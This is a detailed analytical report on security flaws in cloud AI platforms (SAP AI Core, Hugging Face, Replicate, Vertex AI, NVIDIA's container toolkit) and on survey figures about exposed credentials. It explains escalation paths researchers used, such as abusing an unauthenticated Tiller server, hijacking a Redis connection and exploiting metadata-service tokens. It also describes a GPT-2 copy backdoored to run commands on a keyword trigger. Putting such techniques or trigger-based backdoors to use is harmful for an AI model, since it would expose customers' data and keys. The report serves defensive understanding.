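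Some press reports, though not SC Media's, confused the file shares with the logging service, Loki. In Wiz's account, the AWS keys came from Loki and the shares exposed files. Vumetric's *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Expose Customer Data to Cyber Attacks* (2024), which reproduces text from The Hacker News, mentions AWS tokens, customer code and misconfigured shares in one sentence, so the shares appear to be the source of everything. Paganini's *SAPwned flaws in SAP AI core could expose customers' data* (2024) makes the error explicit, describing attackers "obtaining AWS tokens" by exploiting the shares' misconfigurations. Paganini presents this as a quotation from Wiz's report, but Wiz's post contains no such sentence.

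The mistake matters to anyone who uses the case as a checklist, because a company that secured its file shares but not its log store would still expose AWS keys. A thief could also normally use a copied AWS key from outside SAP's network, whereas the researchers could open the shares only from inside it.

### An installer with control of the whole cluster

Helm is a package manager that installs and updates software on a Kubernetes cluster. In version 2, a server called Tiller carried out the installations from inside the cluster. Wiz considered SAP's Tiller server its most interesting finding because it responded to queries and also accepted commands.

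The researchers' first requests for information returned credentials for SAP's internal registry of container images and for an internal Artifactory server, which holds finished software. An intruder could have used these credentials to read SAP's internal software and possibly customer data. The credentials also allowed changes, so an intruder could have planted malicious code in images that SAP's services would later run.

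The researchers then had Tiller install a package that created a pod with full administrative rights over the cluster. From that pod they could enter other customers' pods and read customers' stored secrets. Wiz demonstrated this by retrieving the AWS, SAP HANA and Docker Hub keys in its own test account, all in readable form. The same query returned an SAP key to Google's container registry, and the researchers confirmed that the key gave read and write access to images there.

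Helm's developers explained the missing login in their security guide for version 2. The default installation applied no security settings, so any process in the cluster could give Tiller instructions. Tiller carried them out with its own permissions because it couldn't apply the requester's. A training job could therefore have the same power as a senior administrator. The developers thought this acceptable on a private test cluster, but strongly recommended stricter settings for clusters that many people shared or that held valuable data, both of which applied to SAP AI Core.

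The main setting they recommended made Tiller verify a certificate from each client, which would have stopped the researchers from reading the credentials and installing the package. Limiting Tiller's permissions would have prevented the takeover but wouldn't necessarily have kept the credentials from being read. They also recommended storing Tiller's records as Kubernetes secrets, but this probably wouldn't have helped, since Tiller could still have returned the contents to anyone who asked.

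Helm's developers removed the Tiller server in version 3, released in 2019. Helm now works with the permissions of the person using it. SAP was still running Tiller more than four years later.

Tiller gave the researchers more access than Loki or the file shares. An intruder could still have used it to take over the cluster, and then read customers' data and keys, if SAP had secured only one of the other two services. Securing Tiller alone would have left the logs and shared files open, but Wiz reports no other way to reach the keys that customers had stored.

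### Trust based on network position

SAP's internal services accepted requests based on where they came from. Companies often do this to avoid managing passwords and certificates for dozens of internal programs, and it can work reasonably well if only the company's own programs are on the network. SAP AI Core put customers' programs on the same network, and a filter inside each customer's pod separated them from the internal services.

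The suppliers left it to SAP to restrict access to these services. Grafana Labs expected operators to put a proxy in front of Loki, AWS by default let anyone who could reach a new file share over the network use it, and Helm's developers had designed Tiller's defaults for a private cluster. SAP relied on the Istio sidecar to keep customers away from all three, although Istio's developers advised against using a sidecar that way, so a single loophole in the filter exposed everything behind it. Wiz concluded that stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. That seems right, because getting past the filter gave the researchers little except the ability to send requests.

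Wiz also argued that AI services are especially prone to such failures because they run customers' code. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research company Forrester, instead described the findings as mostly configuration and infrastructure problems that could endanger data in any cloud system (Schuman, 2024, *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI*). Pollard is right about the faults, none of which involved a model. But because SAP AI Core runs customers' code, it gave every customer a place from which to exploit them. The same would be true of any service that runs customers' code, whether or not it involves AI.

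In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak said that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants. The SAP test is weak evidence for that claim, because the researchers got out over the network and never had to break through the container's boundary with the node. Running each pod in its own virtual machine would have protected the shared kernel, but it would not have stopped the researchers' network requests unless SAP had also restricted the network from outside the pod.

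### The repairs and SAP's response

Wiz reported its findings in January 2024, and SAP finished the repairs in May.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| January 25 | Wiz reports its findings to SAP | 0 |
| January 27 | SAP replies and assigns a case number | 2 |
| February 16 | SAP fixes the first vulnerability and replaces the relevant secrets | 22 |
| February 28 | Wiz bypasses the fix with two new vulnerabilities and reports them | 34 |
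| May 15 | SAP deploys fixes for everything Wiz reported | 111 |
| July 17 | Wiz publishes its account | 174 |

Two vulnerabilities defeated SAP's first fix after 12 days. Wiz does not identify them, so it is unclear whether SAP had repaired the network filter or something behind it. SAP had to replace the secrets either way, because a key copied in January would have kept working after SAP fixed the flaw.

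Schuman reported that SAP said it had fixed all the problems before Wiz published. Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, told TechTarget that SAP, Hugging Face and Replicate, the three AI services Wiz tested, had all been collaborative and professional.

In its disclosure guidelines, SAP (2022) asks researchers to wait about three months after a patch before publishing details that others could exploit. Wiz waited nine weeks. SAP wants to give customers time to install patches on their own systems, but this reason hardly applies to a service that SAP runs and repairs itself. The advice in TechRadar's headline, *SAP's AI Core platform has some worrying security flaws, so patch now*, was therefore of little use to customers. As a precaution, customers could have replaced the cloud keys stored in the service. Wiz's timeline does not show whether the secrets that SAP replaced in February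 included any of those keys.

### Whether anyone else used the path

Wiz states that "No customer data was compromised" but gives no evidence for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *SAP AI Core Flaws Expose Sensitive Customer Data and Keys* attributes the statement to SAP, although in Wiz's post it is Wiz's own. Wiz probably meant that its researchers did not misuse or keep customers' data, or that nobody had found signs of a malicious intruder. The researchers did see information belonging to customers, because they listed customers' files and published part of the list. Ben-Sasson also told TechTarget that the team had accessed "millions of confidential AI artifacts" across the three services it tested.

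TechRadar went further and inferred that the researchers had found the flaws before any criminals did. That may be true, but confirming it would require records of who connected to these services during the whole time they were open, and neither company has said how long that was. AWS records connections to a file share in its audit log when the share checks cloud identities. These shares did not, so the log probably had no record of who connected to them. Solo.io's article says the attack went undetected because of a lack of real-time monitoring, but Wiz does not say whether SAP noticed the researchers.

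The evidence that the attack path existed is much stronger. Wiz described each step and published excerpts of what it found. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from alarming discoveries, but SAP had strong reason to dispute a false account. Instead, it changed its service, replaced secrets and reported that the problems were fixed. In early 2024, a customer with basic permissions could therefore go from an ordinary training job to full control of a cluster that held other customers' cloud keys. There is no public evidence that anyone besides Wiz did so.

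## Researchers' tests of other AI services

Besides SAP AI Core, Wiz's researchers broke into Hugging Face and Replicate in tests that the company published in 2024. Hugging Face exposed a node's credentials through the metadata service. Replicate, which runs customers' models for a fee, let a customer's container interfere with another container's network connection.

### Node credentials and a shared registry at Hugging Face

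In the Hugging Face test, Wiz's researchers altered a copy of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, so that it would run their code when loaded. They uploaded it as a private model and queried it through the Inference API, the service for trying out models. Hugging Face's machines loaded the model, which gave the researchers control of a pod on EKS. The researchers also made a version that answered ordinary questions properly and ran commands only when a message contained a particular keyword, so a customer who tried it before adopting it might notice nothing wrong.

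The pod could reach the node's metadata service, so the researchers obtained the node role's credentials. To exchange them for the node's Kubernetes identity, they needed the cluster's name, which they failed to guess. But by default, the node role could look up details of virtual machines, and a label on the machines included the name, so the researchers were able to complete the exchange.

With the node identity, the researchers listed the cluster's pods and read secrets. Wiz believes the secrets could have given access to other customers' data. That is plausible, but Wiz doesn't say what the secrets gave access to or report using them. It also credits "container escape techniques", although none of the steps it describes broke the isolation between the container and the node. The metadata service answered a request from inside the container, and Wiz recommended a hop limit to prevent this.

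Wiz found a separate weakness in Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' AI applications. The researchers first ran code inside a finished application and found the environment "quite restrictive and isolated". They then ran code while Hugging Face was building the application's container image. The build machine was connected to an internal registry that also stored other customers' images, and the researchers could download or overwrite all of them.

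The ability to overwrite images was probably the greater danger. An attacker could have added code to another customer's image, and when the application started, that code would have run in the same environment as the customer's secrets. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the repairs, and the two companies praised each other's cooperation. They had a commercial relationship by then, as Hugging Face had started using Wiz's scanning product by the time Wiz published.

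### A shared request queue at Replicate

Replicate's customers upload models packed in containers. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers uploaded a malicious container and gained administrator rights inside it. They could not extend that access in two common ways, because the pod had no special privileges on its node and lacked the service-account token it needed to communicate with the Kubernetes API server.

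The researchers' container shared a network with a second container in the pod and had permission to inspect and alter network traffic. The researchers saw that the second container had an open, unencrypted connection to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Redis required a password for new connections, and they could not find it in their pod. They therefore inserted their own commands into the second container's connection, which Redis had already authenticated.

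The researchers therefore used another program's access without seeing its credential. Replacing the password regularly would not have prevented this, because Redis checked it only when a connection opened. Encrypting the connection would have stopped the researchers from reading it or inserting commands. Withholding the network permissions from customers' containers would also have stopped them.

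The Redis database managed a queue of requests from multiple customers. Each entry included the model's identifier, the customer's prompt, some information about the customer and an address to notify about progress. To avoid tampering with a stranger's request, the researchers planned their demonstration around a request from another of their own accounts. They replaced its notification address with the address of a server they controlled. The server received both the prompt and the model's answer, and the researchers showed that the server could change the answer.

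Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it promptly. Wiz also warned that an attacker could have queried customers' private models, but did not describe testing this.

### NVIDIA's container software

Most AI workloads use graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA. To use one, a container needs driver files that are stored on the node. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit attaches these files when the container starts. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore affect many cloud services at once.

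In 2024, Wiz discovered that a customer who controlled the container image could make the NVIDIA Container Toolkit attach the node's entire file system to the container. The toolkit checked every location before attaching any of them, so it did not detect when attaching one item changed where the next one led. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in version 1.16.2.

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) describes a second flaw, in which the toolkit started a helper program without restricting the environment variables that could influence it. This let an attacker run code on the node. NVIDIA issued an update, and Wiz tells users to install version 1.17.8.

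Ben-Sasson and his colleague Andres Riancho used the 2024 flaw to compare providers. The abstract of their talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025), states that all the major AI platforms they tested were susceptible. Escaping the container gave them other customers' data only in some cases.

At Replicate, Ben-Sasson and Riancho searched the node's files, starting with Linux's information about running programs, and found the password to the central Redis database. They could use it to read and interfere with other customers' prompts and results. Replicate had fixed the earlier network flaw, but customers still shared a queue, so a new way onto the node exposed the queue again.

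The outcome was worse at DigitalOcean, an American cloud company whose AI service is called Paperspace. The node held Kubernetes credentials with wide permissions, which the researchers used to list more than 700 nodes. They reported access to customers' secrets, source code and models. If the credentials had been limited to one node, as an ordinary kubelet's access to secrets is, an intruder would have started with only that node's secrets.

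Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) also tested Azure Container Instances. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, they described the three outcomes as minor impact, lateral movement that alerted the defenders, and complete takeover, without specifying which service had which outcome. DigitalOcean fits the takeover and Replicate the lateral movement, which leaves Azure with the minor impact. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had earlier described how Azure Container Instances gives each customer a separate node, so an attacker who escapes a container there reaches a machine with no other customer's containers.

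Separate nodes were not a complete defense. *Lost in Normalization* (Black Hat, 2026) describes how researchers started from a GPU container in the same Azure service and stole other customers' credentials. Microsoft had left the image of a sensitive internal component exposed, and the researchers found two new vulnerabilities in the component's code. In *CUDA de Grâce*, Palmiotti and Lovejoy used a GPU driver flaw to escape a container in an Azure AI environment and take over the host machine.

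### The identity behind a Vertex AI job

Google runs Vertex AI training jobs in a project of its own (a project is Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources and permissions). The job still needs data from the customer's project, so Google gives it a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages, with permissions in the customer's project. The job's code can request the service agent's token from the metadata service. Anyone who can run code in the job can therefore use the service agent's permissions, even if their own are much narrower.

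Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described this for training jobs in November 2024, along with a related problem in deployed models. In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) reported two more cases in *Double Agent*, written for the security company XM Cyber. Unit 42 followed up in March 2026 with *Double Agents*, which covered Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents (programs in which a language model uses software tools).

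| Where the code ran | Access the person needed | What the job's identity could reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Permission to create training jobs | Read and change all storage buckets; access all tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse | Unit 42 |
| Deployed model | Permission to deploy a model | Copy every model deployed in the project | Unit 42 |
| Cluster running Ray, a tool for spreading AI work over many machines | The read-only "Viewer" role | Read and write storage and BigQuery | Shparaga and Hasson |
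| Agent Engine | Permission to update an agent | Read storage, chat sessions and the agent's stored memories | Shparaga and Hasson |

An attacker outside the company could also exploit the deployed-model case by posting a poisoned model on a public site for an employee to deploy. Unit 42's test model ran under an identity with read-only access to the cluster. It could still copy the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which are the extra weights produced by training on a customer's own data. Google's web console had disabled exporting for these models, but the files were in a storage bucket that the identity could read.

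These tests crossed boundaries inside one customer's project. Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the ModeLeak attack as stealing a competitor's model, but in Unit 42's own account, other teams had deployed the models in the researchers' project. The test gives a company reason to worry that a junior employee or a malicious model could read everything it keeps in a project, but it did not show one Google customer reading another's models.

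After the researchers extracted tokens, other Google safeguards limited what they could do with them. In the Ray test, the service agent had permission to obtain tokens for other accounts, but those requests failed because the token that Shparaga and Hasson extracted had a limited scope. In its 2026 test, Unit 42 obtained a token whose scope potentially covered Gmail and Google Drive, but the agent lacked the separate permissions needed to access them. The token did let Unit 42 download Google's restricted container images. Altering those images might have affected other customers, but Google confirmed that controls prevent the service agent from altering them.

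#### What Google changed

Unit 42 says Google fixed the specific problems in ModeLeak but does not describe the fixes. Training containers still use the Custom Code Service Agent by default, according to Google Cloud's documentation, which now calls the product Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Unit 42 obtained this identity in 2024, and Shparaga and Hasson obtained it from the Ray cluster. For deployed models, Google says the default identity can read the model files provided to it and tells customers not to rely on any other permissions.

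Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team. After Unit 42's 2026 report, Google changed how developers deploy agents and revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account and give it only the permissions the agent needs.

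Google can reasonably argue that a training job must read data and that customers can choose a narrower identity. That argument is weaker for the Ray cluster, because an administrator has no reason to expect a role called "Viewer" to allow changes to data. Google's console gave people with this read-only role a link to an administrator's command line, where they could obtain a token that allowed such changes.

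Custom service accounts also have limits. When a job runs a model over a large batch of data, Google uses its own service agent to access storage and BigQuery, even if the customer has specified another account. Google allows at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service, so a company with 30 teams training models in one region would need a second project to give each team its own account.

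#### A route for outsiders, and similar cases at Amazon

In 2026, Unit 42 described a way for an outsider to put a malicious model into a customer's Vertex AI project. If a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, Google's software library built a default bucket name from the project's identifier and region, and used that bucket without checking who owned it. An outsider who knew the identifier could create the bucket first, receive the uploaded model and quickly replace it with a malicious one, which would run when the customer deployed it. The malicious model would then give the attacker the same starting point as Unit 42's poisoned model.

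Tests of Amazon's AI services also found overly broad access, according to the textbook chapter. Researchers took over a SageMaker notebook, an interactive page for running code, and obtained the role attached to it. The damage depends on what the customer has allowed that role to do. In Amazon's Bedrock service, a setup tool for agents created a role with access to the container images of every agent in the account. One compromised agent could therefore have altered the others, but it could not have reached another customer's account.

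### A database key that worked for every customer

A flaw in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database service, exposed a much more powerful credential. According to Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, the flaw was in how the service handled one query language, and it let a customer run code on a gateway that many customers shared. The gateway had access to a signing key that could retrieve the main key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region. An attacker could have used it to read and change every database in the service, including Microsoft's own. The attack required only a database query, not an AI model or training job.

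Wiz reported the flaw on November 20, 2025. Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours but did not finish replacing the underlying design and eliminating the key until July 2026. Microsoft says it reviewed access logs and found no unauthorized activity apart from Wiz's tests, which is more specific than anything SAP or Wiz published about SAP AI Core. Microsoft also ran extensive tests for similar flaws and found none.

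### A study that found no route between applications

In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined applications on Hugging Face Spaces, Replicate and the Chinese model-sharing site ModelScope. To see how each platform separated its customers, they built a chatbot that ran whatever the user typed as a system command and deployed it privately on all three. Through the chatbot, they examined its privileges, environment variables and network, and recorded its traffic.

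All three platforms used Kubernetes. The researchers looked for network isolation failures, exposed service-account tokens and unsafe mounts (connections to storage or files outside the container). They found none of these problems between applications on any platform.

This agrees with parts of Wiz's earlier work. Wiz had also found the running environment in Spaces restrictive, and Replicate was already withholding service-account tokens from customers' pods in 2024. The new result suggests that Replicate's fix for its network flaw still worked.

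The result covers known kinds of misconfiguration. Gu and colleagues do not report testing the metadata service or looking for new flaws in container software. Their chatbot did not run in Hugging Face's Inference API, where Wiz had obtained the node role. Their data collection ended in December 2025, seven months before an intruder obtained a node identity at Hugging Face.

#### Credentials that leaked without a break-in

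The same study found many credentials that an attacker could obtain without crossing from one application to another. Hugging Face showed the button for viewing an application's logs only to that application's developer, but any user could retrieve the logs of any public application through the site's API. On Replicate, anyone who had a task's 26-character identifier could read its logs, though an outsider could not realistically guess the identifier. ModelScope restricted its logs to administrators.

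Programs often print more than their developers intend. Hugging Face removed its own access tokens from logs but left other companies' keys visible. Gu and colleagues scanned the code of 972,546 public applications for secrets that reached the logs and for user input that could run as a command. They checked a random sample of the results by hand.

| Possible weakness | Cases flagged | Sample checked | Confirmed in sample | Estimated total among flagged cases |
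|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application writes a secret to its log | 936 | 500 | 94 | About 176 |
| User input can run commands | 1,442 | 300 | 83 | About 400 |

The estimates apply the sample's confirmation rate to all the flagged cases. They are much lower than the numbers in the study's introduction, which lists 936 credential leaks among its "potential vulnerabilities". The estimate for logs may be somewhat too low, because the researchers rejected some cases in which an application printed a key only when a request failed, which is still a leak. At Replicate, they found no confirmed leaks among 3,772 applications with available logs.

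Developers had also written credentials directly into their code or container images. The scan found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 applications. One official Replicate application contained a token for the company's Hugging Face account, and the same token appeared in the images of 76 other applications. Isolation between containers doesn't protect these credentials, because anyone can download a public image and inspect its contents.

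Separation between users of the same application was weak on all three platforms. Different people's requests could share a container, and the platforms did not automatically delete temporary files between sessions. An attacker who took over an application could therefore wait for the next user's data. That data could include credentials, since 138 applications logged keys and similar secrets users had typed in. Applications could also connect to any address on the internet through the standard web ports, so an attacker could easily send out stolen data.

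Hugging Face fixed several of the problems and paid the team $2,369 in rewards. The researchers did not mention the public logs when they wrote to the affected developers, because the logs were still accessible. They also reported 27 applications that appeared to contain deliberate backdoors, and the platforms had removed eight of them.

### Why the tests give no failure rate

Researchers who break into a well-known AI service can give a conference talk about it, but a failed attempt usually leaves them with nothing to present. Most of these reports also come from companies that sell security products. Wiz, Palo Alto Networks and XM Cyber have a commercial reason to publicize weaknesses and much less reason to report unsuccessful tests.

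If researchers broke into 10 of 40 services and published nine of the successes but only three of the 30 failures, a reader would see nine break-ins in 12 reports. The reader might conclude that 75% of services can be broken into, when the true figure would be 25%. Nobody has published the number of unsuccessful tests of AI services, so readers cannot correct for this difference.

The researchers' choice of targets and examples also limits what these tests can show. At Hugging Face, Wiz's researchers worked from a list of common EKS mistakes, which helped them find weaknesses they already knew about. Ben-Sasson and Riancho reportedly used the NVIDIA flaw against more than 10 providers, but they presented three in detail because the outcomes contrasted. One complete takeover among those three does not mean that a third of providers would be completely taken over. The larger number of reports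 about Vertex AI does not show that it is less safe than SageMaker or Azure Machine Learning, since researchers may have spent more time on it.

Gu and colleagues' study is less vulnerable to this bias because they applied the same checks to three platforms and reported finding no flaws. But this result takes up a few lines in a paper mostly about ten kinds of attack that the researchers considered possible. Three platforms are also too few to establish that such flaws are rare. If one platform in three had a flaw that the checks would catch, checking three platforms at random would still find no flaws about 30% of the time.

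## How common the weaknesses are

Published break-ins don't show what share of cloud accounts have a risky setting. A security company can measure that share among its customers by scanning all of their accounts. Datadog, Tenable and Orca Security sell software that does this kind of scanning, and they publish totals. Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys, scanned public training data instead.

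Some of the figures are percentages of machines, some of clusters and some of whole companies, so they are easy to misread. A setting that is wrong on few machines can still be wrong on at least one machine in nearly every company.

### Machines that require the safer metadata version

The longest series measures the share of AWS virtual machines that require version 2 of the metadata service, which resists forged requests. Datadog (2023) put the share at 21%, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) put it at 32%, using data from September 2024. The following year it was about half, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). The next edition of *State of Cloud Security* (Datadog, 2026), updated in November, gives no figure, so the latest available figure is more than a year old.

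The 2024 study also gives a second, higher number: on average, organizations required version 2 on 47% of their machines. Both numbers are correct, but the average counts each organization equally, whatever its size. Suppose one company requires version 2 on 270 of its 900 machines (30%) and another requires it on 60 of its 100 (60%). The share across all 1,000 machines is 33%, but the average of the two companies is 45%. Datadog uses the average to follow adoption so that a few customers with very large fleets don't determine the trend. The lower number is the right one for estimating how many machines an attacker could exploit.

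Companies varied too widely for either number to describe a typical one well. In 2024, 22% of organizations required version 2 on none of their machines and 23% required it on all of them. The requirement was also much more common on newer machines. It applied to 42% of those launched in the two weeks before Datadog collected its data, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Training clusters that add and remove nodes all day therefore probably require version 2 more often than notebook servers that research teams set up years ago.

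Much of the remaining exposure was unnecessary. Datadog's logs showed that 70% of the machines had used only version 2 in the previous two weeks, so their owners could have disabled version 1 without breaking anything. This means at least 38% of all machines accepted version 1 even though nothing on them had recently used it.

A machine that accepts version 1 will give its credentials to an ordinary pod whatever the hop limit, so the 68% of machines that didn't require version 2 in 2024 exposed their credentials to any pods they ran, unless the owner had blocked access some other way. Some of the other 32% were exposed too. Datadog credits part of the improvement to the Amazon Linux 2023 image, which requires version 2 by default, but Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* notes that the image also has a hop limit of 2. A company that moves its nodes to this image therefore improves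 its score in the survey, but its pods may still be able to get the node's credentials.

### What the node's credentials would open

Datadog's 2024 study comes closest to measuring what a pod would gain from its node's credentials. It found that 10% of the EKS clusters it examined had a dangerous node role. Datadog called a role dangerous if it had full administrator rights, could be used to gain them, gave broad access to data (such as all of a company's S3 buckets), or allowed its holder to connect to other machines in the account.

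On Google's managed Kubernetes service, the corresponding figure was 15% of clusters. In 6% of clusters, the nodes used Google's default account with unrestricted scope, and in the other 9% they used a customer-created account with similar privileges. Datadog left out Azure because it had too little data.

An EKS cluster counted as dangerous if even one of its managed node groups had such a role, so the share of node groups with one is probably below 10%. By comparison, over 18% of AWS machines in general had excessive permissions, mostly to read data. Companies seem to take somewhat more care with node roles than with the roles of other machines.

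Datadog's 10% figure doesn't account for attackers exchanging a node role for the node's Kubernetes identity. Trinh and Nguyen showed that this exchange works even when the role has no AWS permissions, so a cluster that Datadog counted as safe could still let one pod read the secrets of other pods on the same node. Datadog also didn't check whether pods in the 10% could obtain the role. It assumed that they could by default, which was more accurate in 2024 than it is now, because AWS has since lowered the hop limit for its simplest managed node groups.

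The figures for machines that accept version 1 (68%) and machines that have a dangerous role (10%) describe different sets of machines, so they can't be combined to find the share with both faults. Even if they described the same set, that share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Multiplying them gives 6.8%, which would be correct only if the two faults were unrelated. They may well be related, because an administrator who is careless about one tends to be careless about the other.

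### Notebooks with risky defaults

Tenable and Orca Security have surveyed AI services directly, and their findings about notebooks are the most relevant to credentials taken from inside a workload. In March 2025, Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 91% of organizations using Amazon SageMaker had at least one notebook with root access, which gives the user administrator rights on the notebook's machine. The unrounded figure was 90.5%, according to AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025). Orca Security had published a similar count the year before in its *2024 State of AI Security Report* (2024) and repeated it in its *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026).

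| Organizations using SageMaker | Orca Security, January–August 2024 | Tenable, published March 2025 | Orca Security, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access on a notebook | 98% | 90.5% | 75.8% |
| Version 2 of the metadata service not required on a notebook | 77% | Not among the headline findings | 47.9% |
| Administrator role attached to a notebook | 4% | Not among the headline findings | 6.3% |

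Root access is probably the least important weakness in the table for credential theft, though it sounds the most alarming. SageMaker gives users root access to the notebook's own machine by default. An intruder with root access can change every file on that machine, which harms the notebook's users, but the cloud permissions come from the role attached to the notebook. An ordinary user can generally use that role without root access. The last row therefore matters more, although its figure is small, because an intruder in one of those notebooks could take over the company's whole AWS account.

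Tenable found that 77% of organizations using Google's Vertex AI notebooks had at least one that ran under the default Compute Engine service account, which Tenable calls overprivileged. Code in such a notebook can use that account's permissions, which in many projects allow it to change most of what the project contains. Tenable's press release, *Research Reveals Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* (2025), shortened this to "77% of organizations" having the account configured in their notebooks. It omitted "at least one", so a reader could easily think it meant all their notebooks.

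#### Why "at least one" produces large percentages

Suppose a company has ten notebooks, each with a 20% chance of a bad setting. If the notebooks are independent, the chance that all ten are fine is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The company therefore has about an 89% chance of having at least one bad notebook, although on average only two of the ten would be bad.

| Chance that one notebook is bad | Company with 1 notebook | With 3 | With 10 | With 30 |
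|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Tenable's survey found that 91% of organizations had at least one notebook with root access, but this figure is compatible with very different rates per notebook. The rate would be 91% if every organization had one notebook, and about 21% if every organization had ten independent ones. The real rate is probably high, because root access is the default.

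Notebooks in one company are rarely independent, though. If a team creates all ten from one template, either all of them have the weakness or none do, and the company's chance of having at least one weak notebook stays at 20%. Real companies fall between 20% and 89%, which is why a survey should include both the share of notebooks affected and the share of organizations affected.

Orca Security reported in 2024 that 95% of organizations had at least one AWS machine without version 2 of the instance metadata service configured, but only 35% of machines lacked it. These figures cover AWS machines in general, not just those running AI workloads.

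Older SageMaker storage buckets have predictable names, which an outsider can guess and in some cases register first. Orca Security's 2024 study found that 45% of SageMaker buckets had such names. Its 2026 study found that 86% of organizations had at least one such bucket, and described this as nearly double. But the first figure is a share of buckets and the second is a share of organizations, and that difference alone could account for the apparent doubling. If 45% of buckets still had predictable names, independently of one another, a company with three buckets would have an 83% chance of owning at least one, and a company with four would have a 91% chance. Elsewhere, the 2026 study reports the same finding as 92.9%.

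Orca Security's more prominent claim in the 2026 study, that 80% of SageMaker organizations run with all five core insecure defaults, cannot be right as stated. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists the five as root access, no requirement for version 2 of the metadata service, direct internet access, no custom private network, and no encryption with AWS's key management service. Only 47.9% of the organizations did not require version 2, so at most 47.9% can have all five defaults. The figures for individual settings are more useful, and most of the settings improved. Root access fell by 22 percentage points in two years, and failure to require version 2 fell by 29.

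#### Tenable's later edition

Tenable's next edition, in 2026, led with a different question, so it doesn't show whether the 91% and 77% have changed. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organizations had overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services could use. The exposure was critical for 13% of organizations (Tenable, *Cloud AI Research Report 2026*, 2026). The AI findings drew on data up to December 2025 (Voice&Data, *Tenable report warns of growing AI exposure gap in cloud environments*, 2026).

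The 18% is a better measure of credential risk than root access, because it concerns what a stolen role could do. Tenable also found that 73% of SageMaker roles and 70% of the roles for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service were inactive. It describes these as privileges waiting for an attacker to claim them, but that is true only if the attacker can start a job under the role or change who may use it. A pod can't get an inactive role's credentials from the metadata service, because no machine is running under that role.

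### Long-lived keys for AI services

Companies are adopting cloud AI services quickly, and many use permanent keys to access them. From September 2025 to September 2026, the share of organizations using hosted AI services rose from 17% to 23% on Google Cloud, 13% to 21% on AWS and 11% to 16% on Azure, according to Datadog's November 2026 edition.

Each provider offers a long-lived key as an easy way to start. Nearly half of the organizations using Google's Gemini had long-lived Gemini keys, but only 17% of those using Amazon Bedrock had Bedrock keys. Azure creates keys automatically with each AI resource, and 97% of organizations left them switched on. In a separate sample, Orca Security found that 94% of organizations using Azure OpenAI still allowed keys. Because Azure's keys are on by default, these figures don't measure how many developers use them, but nearly all of these organizations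 have a usable key that someone could copy.

A thief with one of these keys can run models at the owner's expense or sell the access to others, but the key doesn't ordinarily open the company's storage. The older, general-purpose keys, which services such as SAP AI Core ask customers to hand over, often do. Datadog found that 30% of AWS users (accounts for people or programs) with an active access key had a key more than three years old in 2026, up from 20% in 2023. The share rose from about 17% to 29% for Google Cloud service accounts, and fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13% for applications on Azure's identity service.

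The credentials that a node gets from its metadata service expire within hours, so a thief can use them only briefly. But an intruder who copied a customer's access key out of a training container in 2023 can still use it today if the customer has neither replaced it nor blocked requests from unexpected networks.

### Working keys in public training data

The largest count of exposed credentials in AI comes from public datasets. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (2026), by Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security, describes a scan of all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets. The scan found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

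The word "working" matters because many strings that look like keys aren't. Truffle Security used its own open-source scanner, TruffleHog, whose method *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The scanner first searches for text in the format that a given provider uses for its keys. It then tests each candidate by sending the provider a harmless request that requires a login. For an AWS key, the request only looks up which account the key belongs to, and the key is live if AWS returns an answer.

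Demir and colleagues ran the same tool on about ten million websites. It flagged about two million candidates for 14 services, but checking with the providers confirmed only 1,748 of them. Most of the false alarms were tracking codes and similar strings that happened to look like GitHub tokens. For AWS, whose keys have a more distinctive format, 283 of 1,515 candidates worked. Many of the others were presumably real keys that their owners had since canceled.

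A live key may still give access to very little. For some of the keys it found, Truffle Security also asked the providers for sizes and permissions, without reading any stored data.

| Credential | Live | What the further checks found |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access keys | 3,343 | 907 could list storage buckets |
| Google Cloud service-account keys | 8,557, across 3,811 projects | 1,926 were administrator keys for Firebase, Google's app-development service; one had full ownership of a project |
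| Database logins | 8,594 | Half of the MongoDB databases held less than about 3 megabytes; the largest held 618 gigabytes |

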